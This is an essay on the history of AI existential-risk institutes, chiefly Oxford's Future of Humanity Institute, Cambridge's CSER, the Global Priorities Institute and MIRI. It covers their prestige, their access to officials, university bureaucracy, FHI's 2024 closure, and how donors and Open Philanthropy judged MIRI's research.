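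When *Superintelligence* appeared, few people had used a machine that could hold a conversation. Readers had little except the argument and the author's standing to help them decide whether to take the danger seriously. By 2025 they had ChatGPT, and hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most distinguished, had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky and Soares did not need to be eminent, because these specialists had already said that the danger was real.

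Bostrom's career also suggests that a post at Oxford was not enough, since he had led FHI for nine years before *Superintelligence* came out and the institute's income rose sharply. A distinguished publisher was not enough either. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared in an Oxford University Press book in 2008, but Gates and Musk did not start recommending the subject then.

Oxford probably helped Bostrom most before his book was published. He began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI gave him several years to write it and colleagues to discuss the drafts with. In January 2011 it held a conference on machine intelligence, where participants read an early manuscript and Demis Hassabis, who had just helped found the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. Stuart Russell gave the main address at another FHI conference in 2013, the year before the book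 appeared with his praise. MIRI's Singularity Summits also attracted notable speakers, so Oxford was not the only way to meet such people, but an academic conference was a natural place for them to examine a long argument in detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares's success is good evidence that authors without academic standing could win a large public hearing in 2025. It does not show that they could have done so in 2014, or that Bostrom's book had done nothing to prepare their readers.

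People who worry about AI still disagree about which kind of messenger works best. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts MIRI with moderates who want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. The moderates think these audiences prefer a cautious, conventional speaker. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to somebody who states the danger plainly. Both could be right, since professors and voters have different reasons to be wary.

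### Access to officials

Officials have little time and answer to other people for the advice they take, so prestige should matter a good deal to them. FHI's record fits this. Eight of its staff gave evidence or presentations to the British Parliament. Bostrom was invited to address the United Nations General Assembly's 70th session about international security and AI. Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk, and Britain's prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly.

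Besides lending its name, Oxford helped FHI through the Martin School, which pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world. When they could, the school supported their work with policymakers. According to Sandberg, FHI's policy work also grew as governments came to see the relevance of its subjects, and the Covid-19 pandemic made global risks much more prominent. FHI's researchers then set up a forecasting project that gave officials in several countries tailored analysis and drew 10,000 users a day.

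As a member of the House of Lords, Rees sat on its committee on risk assessment, which reported in 2021 on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Members help choose the questions such a committee asks and agree its recommendations, whereas outside experts can only answer the questions. Few institutes have a founder in the legislature, so CSER's success here would be difficult to copy.

MIRI had much less access for most of its history, but that changed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders published a video of a conversation with Yudkowsky and Soares, which he had travelled to Berkeley to record. According to yomoyomo, Sanders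 asked what it would mean for AI to discard humanity, and Yudkowsky answered that everyone would die.

Another member of Congress seems to have changed his mind because of the argument itself. The blogger thezvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the danger. In September 2026, Casar and Sanders introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human cognition, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. Casar is the clearest counterexample to the view that officials listen only to professors, but he is only one of 535 members of Congress.

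Most of the others paid attention after a warning from inside the industry. In the same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on giving AI the intended goals, publicly agreed. Soares had struggled to get lawmakers' attention, but when he now arrived in Washington to meet one representative, about six came through the room with basic questions, such as how much time was left.

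Polls also moved quickly. David Shor, a pollster quoted by thezvi, found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Some 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. These polls measure what voters fear, not whose warnings they believe. Another poll in thezvi's post comes closer to measuring trust. It found that the heads of AI companies were even less popular than politicians as holders of power.

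Coxon had standing because he had worked on the technology and given up the job, though he was neither famous nor an executive. Some listeners were still suspicious. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* points out that alarming predictions also excite investors, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason to distrust a chief executive's warning, but a weaker reason to distrust an employee who leaves just before the sale and gives up far more than an eminent scientist does by joining an advisory board.

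## What universities required of the research they hosted

The names of Oxford and Cambridge helped FHI and CSER reach officials, journalists and donors. The universities also employed the institutes' staff and administered their money. A university can restrict research without forbidding it. If it provides no money of its own, researchers have to study whatever grant-makers will pay for. It can also turn down the people an institute wants to appoint, or take so long over paperwork that the opportunity for a project passes. FHI had all of these problems, and the slow paperwork did the most damage.

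### Topics that paid the bills

In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that they felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning papers an ordinary university department would recognise as good work. They sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them. The European project on human enhancement and the later study of insurers' models were both partly work of this kind.

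FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, along with 43 other articles and chapters and five books. Sandberg admits that researchers may have done a fair amount of this work to fulfil grants, and that some people worried about a lack of focus.

One of them, a LessWrong commenter discussing where to donate, could see only Bostrom and Sandberg doing research on AI risk, and concluded that much less than half of any extra money would pay for more of it. Bostrom blamed the scattered topics largely on a shortage of unrestricted funding. Without enough private donors, he replied, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and the grants forced FHI to do some less relevant work. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors treated that work as a reason not to give, since FHI needed their money to stop doing it.

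This complaint is more about funders than about Oxford. The European Union would have wanted the promised reports from researchers at any institution, and MIRI avoided such obligations only because it found donors who wanted to fund Friendly AI. Oxford did surround FHI with colleagues who judged it by its papers.

More generous donors largely solved the problem. Ough reports that the pressure to publish in traditional ways decreased over time. Sandberg writes that after Open Philanthropy's grants, FHI was free to expand its research in the ways it thought would make the most difference. It later started a programme on whether AI systems might have feelings.

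### Whom Oxford would appoint

Even with funding, FHI could not choose its staff freely, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. It helped if a candidate's work made sense to them. At his interview in July 2005, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the panel. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he writes that he apparently impressed them with his interdisciplinary knowledge and his ability to design websites, which was unheard of in the philosophy faculty at the time.

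Senior researchers were harder to appoint. Sandberg says that hiring them was "nearly impossible to arrange" if their discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. FHI's main subjects came to include AI and engineered diseases, so it had the most trouble recruiting experienced people in the fields where it most needed them. Oxford also made it very difficult to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. FHI could invite Yudkowsky to lecture and could publish his chapters, but it would have struggled to hire him. Sandberg says that Oxford's restriction hurt minorities and sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

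The people FHI did hire had to accept Oxford's pay scales. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who started as an unpaid intern, doing chores such as looking after the coffee machine, and then became a junior administrator on a salary of "next to nothing". FHI was lucky to find people like that, and few institutes could plan on doing so.

There is a good case for the outside panels, however. Sandberg and Bostrom had belonged to the same online group of transhumanists (people who want to radically improve human biology), and they lodged in the same house when Sandberg arrived in Oxford. Sandberg turned out to be an excellent choice, but a university has reason to want somebody besides the director to examine the next candidate. The panels also helped give an Oxford post its value, because journalists and officials trusted FHI's researchers partly on the assumption that Oxford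 had been selective. They would have had less reason to trust the affiliation if Bostrom could have appointed anyone he liked.

FHI found some ways around the rules. It made people such as the economist Robin Hanson research associates, and in 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, which brought in promising young researchers for two years. Applicants for its ordinary jobs had often seemed too narrow and had shown little interest in connecting their work with other people's. The philosophy faculty was not responsible for this, since universities generally train researchers to specialise.

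### 308 emails

One of FHI's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", the work needed to read and write 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into an account where FHI could spend it, after both the funder and the university had approved the grant. At three minutes an email, one Oxford is about 15 hours. A large project can absorb that, but it may use up a good part of the benefit of a small grant.

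University administration could prevent work as well as delay it. When Covid-19 arrived, FHI's Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the first wave. He wanted to forecast several months ahead for the whole world, so that the project could warn governments about a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Oxford would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside the university, and the expansion never happened.

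Late warnings matter in an epidemic because infections multiply. If they double every week, an outbreak grows about a thousandfold during a ten-week delay. Nobody knows whether governments would have acted on Kulveit's forecasts. But he told Ough that universities process grants on a different timescale from a crisis, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. This is a serious objection to putting such an institute in a university, because some of those risks could develop quickly.

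FHI's support staff did most of the administrative work. Bostrom recalls that one of them, Tanya Singh, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. He had designed FHI to spare its researchers from bureaucracy, and he doubts that even they fully appreciated the staff's work. Relying on that sort of effort makes an institute vulnerable to one person's departure.

### From the largest grant to the freeze

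Open Philanthropy's grants of 2017 and 2018 gave FHI the unrestricted money it had wanted for a decade. FHI set up new teams and gave them wide autonomy. Just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, and people were squeezing desks into every space they could find.

With the money, FHI's difficulties shifted from research topics to administration. Open Philanthropy had attached few conditions, but FHI could spend the money only through Oxford, and the philosophy faculty had to arrange a contract and salary for each new employee. FHI was now larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. According to Sandberg, much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

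Several members of staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment, so only the staff's side is public. In 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some kind of administrative obstruction, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Ten people voted for the risk that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents and never reach anyone, and no suggestion got more than 15 votes.

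The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. It was aimed at FHI, unlike the hiring pauses many employers introduced during the pandemic, and it outlasted the emergency, though FHI negotiated occasional exceptions. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that FHI needed more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received, which is understandable because FHI had bypassed the faculty through its biggest donor.

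In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. He sent the letter to FHI's staff and some allies, and somebody else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter well-meaning but told Ough that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

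FHI's AI governance team left in the same year. Allan Dafoe had started it in 2017 to study how companies and governments should manage advanced AI, because a technical method for making AI safe would be of little use if nobody adopted it. The team became FHI's largest, but according to Sandberg it left to escape the faculty administration's restrictions. Its success as an independent organisation suggests that those restrictions had been holding it back, rather than a lack of money or talent. FHI also lost the team whose work governments found easiest to use.

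When Singh left in June 2022, FHI was back to the size it had been when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

### The email, the investigation and the closure

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted an apology from Bostrom on Twitter. In 1996, at age 23, Bostrom had written to the transhumanists' mailing list that black people were "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. He had then used a racial slur to describe how most people would interpret the remark. A critic, Émile P. Torres, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself when he learned it was about to come out.

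In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely, but he also said that he was not an expert on whether genes contributed to differences in ability between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

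Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do anything for FHI. The staff asked the university what would happen to them. Ough heard that it refused to discuss the matter with anyone but Bostrom, the suspended director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He went back to work, but FHI had spent seven months without a leader.

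Late that year the faculty announced it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. The researcher Lewis Hammond told Ough he heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who came to ask for his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg handed in his laptop and wrote that he had lost part of his "extended mind".

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. The spokesperson recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue it. This does not explain why FHI had to close. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and that when he asked whether the email had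 played a part, the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

The dates partly support Oxford's answer about the email, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. The email may still have mattered at the end, when FHI needed somebody in the university to rescue it. The explanation about bandwidth is less convincing, because FHI was much smaller by 2024 than in 2019, and Oxford evidently still wanted research on the future of AI. Within four months of closing FHI, it announced a new laboratory in the same faculty, the Human-Centered AI Lab. According to Ough, the lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy.

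### Had FHI brought it on itself?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before he went to CSER, thinks outsiders have heard too much about Oxford's bureaucracy and too little about FHI's behaviour. "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", he wrote in a comment that Ough quotes. Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. These minor lapses made work for administrators who got no credit for FHI's successes.

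When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, his new colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant, but he began meeting the man once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and he gave up part of an Easter holiday to sort out a visa emergency.

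This is the best evidence that FHI's conduct made a difference, because the rules had stayed the same and only FHI's behaviour had changed, though it comes from the person who made the change. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that Oxford sometimes behaved very badly, and that by the end both sides may have been too resentful for monthly meetings to help. He advises people with strange ideas to be easy to deal with in every other way.

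Sandberg partly agrees, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but perhaps not in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that his stubbornness also protected the research. A more agreeable director might have let the faculty steer FHI towards respectable topics, and one who sat on more committees might never have finished *Superintelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom made many of the right decisions about intellectual independence, though some had serious downsides. But FHI also fought over many things that had no bearing on its ideas, such as using Outlook, and this left it with less goodwill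 for the disputes that did.

FHI was already uncooperative in 2011, yet the faculty put up with it for another nine years, so its conduct alone cannot explain the timing. The difference by 2020 was its size. An administrator may forgive a few eccentrics for missing forms, but cannot do the job when forty people miss them. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the number of rules was growing.

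### A neighbour in the same faculty

Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) partly tests whether FHI or its host was the problem. GPI opened in 2018 in the same philosophy faculty to study how people can do the most good, and its subjects included existential risk and AI. The two institutes shared a building after FHI moved offices in 2021. They also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's operating costs.

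GPI kept hiring while FHI could not. One forum user suggested that this was because an outside foundation employed GPI's staff, but a former FHI researcher replied that, to their knowledge, most or all of the staff were university employees. Open Philanthropy did pay part of its grants through a separate charity, Effective Ventures, so GPI may have had some way to avoid Oxford's procedures. Even so, the faculty clearly did not object to every donor-funded institute that studied the far future.

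Academics could more easily recognise GPI as one of their own. Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* describes how the founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, had built a community of academics in philosophy and economics. Vivalt, the incoming director, was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, the institute held 20 academic workshops and sent young economists on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Its publications appeared in well-known philosophy and economics journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *American Economic Review*.

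Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A faculty can take credit for such papers. FHI's policy advice and forecasts might do more good than a paper in *Ethics*, but they did little for the faculty by its own standards.

Ough cited GPI as an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but it later closed, at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason. The faculty may have decided to close it, its own staff may have chosen to, or the reason may have been money.

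The same faculty let GPI hire but stopped FHI from doing so, which suggests that FHI's size, its conduct or the kind of work it did was part of the cause. The comparison does not suggest that conventional work protects an institute from closure, since GPI lasted seven years and FHI nineteen.

### Cambridge's terms

CSER has outlived both Oxford institutes, but the people who ran it had less control than Bostrom did. Ó hÉigeartaigh took the job at Cambridge somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. He was far from being a professor, and the centre had a board of senior professors who mostly worked in other fields and saw its purpose differently. He has described his role as carrying out a shared vision on which he was one influence among many. In 2015 he considered resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. He now thinks that if he had wanted to pursue his own vision, he should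 have become a professor first and started something smaller.

Much of the pressure at CSER came from the eminent people whose names had got the centre taken seriously. They had their own ideas about which risks mattered, and a junior manager could not overrule them. Bostrom, who founded FHI and directed it until it closed, got his way far more often, sometimes to the faculty's detriment.

CSER's researchers also worked under the usual conditions of grant-funded science. The centre's first large grant funded a project with five specified parts, so it had to recruit people for those parts. Most posts ended when their funding did, and even the director's job was for a fixed term. Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who worked there, was nonetheless positive about it. He told CRASSH, the Cambridge centre that housed CSER, that real engagement across disciplines is often extremely difficult,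 but that with the right organisation and people "there is plenty of space for such work". The interview appeared on CRASSH's own website, where complaints would be unlikely, and Currie was about to leave for a lectureship in Exeter's department of sociology, philosophy and anthropology.

### Currie's case for creative science

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Currie argues that the incentives of modern science suit cautious work, while the study of existential risk needs creative work. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit the problem it faces. A field with reliable methods and plenty of data should reward people for steady output. Existential risk research, by contrast, has to deal with unprecedented events, great uncertainty and the public, as Currie points out in the summary to the paper's 2024 reprint in an anthology on global risk.

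He distinguishes "cold" searches for ideas from "hot" ones. A cold search stays close to what already works and makes small improvements, while a hot search jumps to distant possibilities, most of which turn out to be useless. Computer scientists use the same metaphor in a method called simulated annealing. A program looks for the best solution to a problem by making random changes to the one it has. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount d with probability

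e^(−d/T),

where T is the "temperature". If d is 1, the program accepts the worse solution about 61% of the time when T is 2, but only about 2% of the time when T is 0.25. A cold program behaves like a climber who only ever walks uphill and so gets stuck on the nearest small hill. A hot one sometimes goes down into a valley and finds a mountain on the other side.

Short contracts keep researchers on safe projects. Suppose that a safe project has an 80% chance of producing something worth 1 unit to the public, and an adventurous one has a 10% chance of producing something worth 20. On average, the public gets 0.8 units from the safe project and 2 from the adventurous one. But a researcher who needs one publication to get the next job should choose the safe project, because it is eight times as likely to provide one.

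FHI's history partly supports this argument. Its researchers spent part of their early years on topics they thought less important, and the forecasting project failed because it did not fit the usual form of a university grant. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of money. But FHI made its researchers' problem worse by relying on short contracts. Sandberg says the contracts filtered out careerists, but they must also have put off experienced academics who would have had to leave permanent posts.

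Philosophers disagree about how strongly academic rewards favour caution. The special issue that published Currie's paper, listed on the page *Creativity in Science*, also includes "The Natural Selection of Conservative Science" and "The Credit Incentive to Be a Maverick". Academics admire originality, and someone who opens a new subject can become far more famous than someone who adds a detail to an old one. Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation appeared in a leading philosophy journal before FHI existed.

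GPI's publications suggest that journal referees will consider almost any question, however strange the conclusion, if they know how to check the argument. *The Monist* published "Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?", and *Ethics* published "In Defence of Fanaticism".

The best reply to Currie is that a field without experiments needs caution more than other fields do. Most ideas from a hot search are wrong. A chemist can discard a bad idea after a week in the laboratory, but a bad idea about human extinction may last for years unless somebody examines it. In a 2010 paper on what they called the anthropic shadow, Bostrom, Sandberg and Milan Ćirković applied Bostrom and Tegmark's earlier point about the Earth's survival to a wider range of disasters, whose frequency survivors will tend to underestimate. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening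 in each era and kills everyone half the times it happens. Of every four worlds, two escape the disaster, one suffers it and survives, and one dies. Survivors would see the disaster in the history of one world in three, although the true rate is one in two.

The idea of an anthropic shadow was original and its arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is less clear what survivors should conclude from it. In 2024, 14 years after a creative institute produced the idea, the more conventional GPI circulated a working paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", that challenged it in detail. Such slow checking is useful whichever side is right, and universities are good at rewarding it.

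The reply is much weaker for research that no journal would publish. Referees could not have checked Kulveit's forecasts in time to be useful, and Dafoe's team was trying to influence decisions that companies and governments were about to make. Currie's argument also leaves room for caution later. Simulated annealing starts hot, with a wide search, and cools gradually. FHI tried to do something similar by opening up subjects and then handing them to others. A university is better suited to the cooler stage, when referees and appointment panels know what good work looks like. Oxford did take FHI in during the hot stage, but James Martin was paying for it at the time.

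## Who checks research done outside universities?

Academics have to satisfy examiners, referees and appointment panels to earn a doctorate, publish a paper or get a job. Companies lose customers if their products don't work. MIRI faced little of either kind of scrutiny. In its first decade it submitted few papers to journals and sold almost nothing except tickets to the Singularity Summit. Its donors decided whether it could carry on, and most of them could not follow a proof about programs that rewrite themselves.

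A donor in that position could ask an expert, but hardly anyone had studied Friendly AI except people who already supported MIRI, and an expert who hadn't studied it could say little more than that it looked odd.

### A few large donors

In early 2011 MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that the institute had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Thiel's share was therefore between 36% and 50%. Without it, MIRI's income would not have covered its spending of about $500,000 a year, even on the higher estimate.

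This dependence was not new. *SIAI* (2011), a study of MIRI's tax returns by a LessWrong user who was considering a donation, found that Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra had together given $323,000 in 2007. The user had expected many small gifts from enthusiasts.

MIRI's income later grew, and Open Philanthropy replaced Thiel as the main donor:

| Period | MIRI's income or budget | Largest known contribution |
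|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $500,000–700,000 | $250,000 from Thiel |
| 2015 | $1.6m | not known |
| 2016 | $1.6m–2m expected from others | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2018–2020 | about $2.5m a year (a cautious plan) | $1.25m a year from Open Philanthropy |
| 2020–2021 | about $7.3m a year (planned) | $4.38m a year through Open Philanthropy |

Smaller donors still mattered. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 people in its 2018 fundraiser, about $2,700 each.

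Relying on a few sympathetic donors left MIRI free to change direction, but any of them might lose interest. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy usually avoided giving more than half of an organisation's funding because that would leave the total "fragile". It made its 2017 grant conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had exceeded its own limit, and MIRI expected that year's grant and the rest of an earlier one to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gave $1.46 million of the new money through Open Philanthropy.

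American charities have to publish their tax returns, so outsiders could at least check MIRI's accounts. The returns show that someone stole $118,803 from MIRI in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Donors had no similar document they could use to judge the quality of the research.

### What GiveWell wanted to see

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked for achievements or endorsements that an outsider could recognise. MIRI's staff accepted that they had to prove themselves. One of their ideas was a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the confusing research on subjects such as diet. If it succeeded, people who knew nothing about AI could see that MIRI reasoned well. The staff blamed their thin record partly on changes of plan. They said the programming language Flare might have impressed people, but Yudkowsky had decided it solved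 the wrong problem. Karnofsky replied that he understood but would still wait for the achievements.

Karnofsky had said that talking to Jaan Tallinn might change his mind about MIRI, but when they spoke, it did not. By May 2012, after many conversations with MIRI's supporters, he no longer thought his doubts came from knowing too little about AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his long post on LessWrong, explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI.

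Three of Karnofsky's objections concerned the theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if MIRI switched on a superintelligence it had proved Friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, arguing that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer design, in which a very powerful AI might be a "tool" that gives advice instead of an "agent" that acts. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route, but the driver decides whether to take it. Finally, he thought AI would probably develop in ways that made MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals irrelevant.

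The rest of the post was about MIRI itself. Karnofsky had watched its best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, speak at the Summits, and suspected that they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality but did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball don't show that their author can play. He also complained about the theft, and concluded that donors could probably help MIRI's mission more by withholding money than by giving it.

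Karnofsky still thought reducing existential risk was a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors put money aside for whichever organisations turned out to deserve it.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and told him that the complaints were generally either correct or ones MIRI had never answered clearly in writing. In a longer reply, he admitted that MIRI's leaders had often run it irrationally and said it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought that commercial products would have been a distraction and that nobody can get quick feedback on a forecast about the next 30 years. He also pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work.

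Yudkowsky replied that even a tool that only gives advice has to search through possible plans and decide which to present, and a plan could look excellent to its users while having consequences they had not thought to ask about. He argued that somebody would have to understand such dangers whichever kind of machine people built, and that MIRI existed to train such people. Muehlhauser added that companies would soon turn tools into machines that act for themselves, because they could make more money from them.

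These replies improved MIRI's case without giving donors a new way to check it. Karnofsky noted that the replies worked best if MIRI had a very broad mission, and that a broad mission made MIRI harder to judge. Donors can hold an institute accountable for a narrow task, but if it offers to do whatever will reduce the danger from AI, they have to trust its staff. He therefore compared MIRI's staff with those of every other charity seeking donations. Muehlhauser thought it was enough to compare MIRI with the few organisations working on the same problem.

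Karnofsky's test was reasonable for a donor, but passing it would have shown only that the team was capable. A profitable translation program would not have been evidence that MIRI's theory of Friendly AI was correct, because judging that required someone to read the theory.

### Papers without their purpose

In 2015, after MIRI had turned to mathematical research, donors were still asking for outside confirmation. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* quotes two of them. Maxwell Fritz, a trader, wrote that people like him didn't "have a clue" and needed to hear from impressive experts with no connection to MIRI. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, warned that anyone who knew academia would distrust an institute that published its own papers.

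MIRI replied that it had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014. It had also won the fourth-largest project grant in the Future of Life Institute's competition, $83,000 a year for three years. Donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment would probably have to wait another year or two, because most computer scientists had only just heard of the subject.

MIRI's researchers had needed some trial and error to get the papers published. More than once, referees had found a result interesting but rejected the paper because the reasons given for caring about AI seemed too strange. The researchers began submitting versions without those reasons and posting the full versions online.

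Focusing on formal logic helped MIRI get papers through peer review, but it made them less useful as evidence for donors. A referee who accepts a theorem about formal logic has checked the logic but hasn't assessed whether the theorem makes AI safer. FHI's researchers had made a similar compromise in their early years, but MIRI did so without a university asking it to.

### Twelve reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky now led, tried to judge the theory directly. It asked MIRI for its five best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy's staff assessed it. Dewey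 also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote down beforehand what he expected. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published these predictions with his replies to the reviewers:

| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What outside reviewers thought |
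|---|---|---|
| A logical system that reasons about itself | 10% | Impressive, and few people could have done it |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | Competent but not exciting |
| Learning from answers that arrive late | 8% | Added little; one found gaps in a proof |
| Approximating hard calculations (a draft) | 25% | Very mixed |

The first paper was about the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a program has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does. It described working software in which one proof-checking logical system can check proofs about another, and so on for any chosen number of layers. Each extra layer needs a slightly stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research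 Agenda*, 2016). Open Philanthropy's own advisers were less interested. One found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but doubted that it would make AI safer, because real systems would probably rely on rules of thumb and seldom prove theorems.

The late-answers paper shows that a careful reviewer can catch a problem a donor would never have noticed. Its proof used a rule that limits how likely a random total is to reach a given number. The rule works only if that number is fixed in advance, but here the number itself depended on chance. The reviewer showed that this could give absurd results. If the number is always equal to the total, for instance, the total is certain to reach it, whatever limit the rule gives. Soares, who had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found the result incorrect, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". A co-author posted clarifications, and the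 theorem still held.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its main research agenda had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other work the funder might support. It judged the reviewed papers comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic language had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

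Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, a third of what it would have given per year if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. It was unsure of its judgment because few people were qualified to assess the work, and it noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of its advisers. It also wanted to reward MIRI for having described, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and it took into account the time MIRI's staff had put into the review.

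### How much should the verdict count?

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky argued that the most useful ideas in AI safety would have simple cores, so they would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He wrote that when MIRI produced a difficult proof, it was usually because the researchers were still confused.

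If he is right, a poor review is weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when there has been no progress and 70% of the time when there has. A donor who starts out thinking progress is 50% likely should then lower that figure only to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%.

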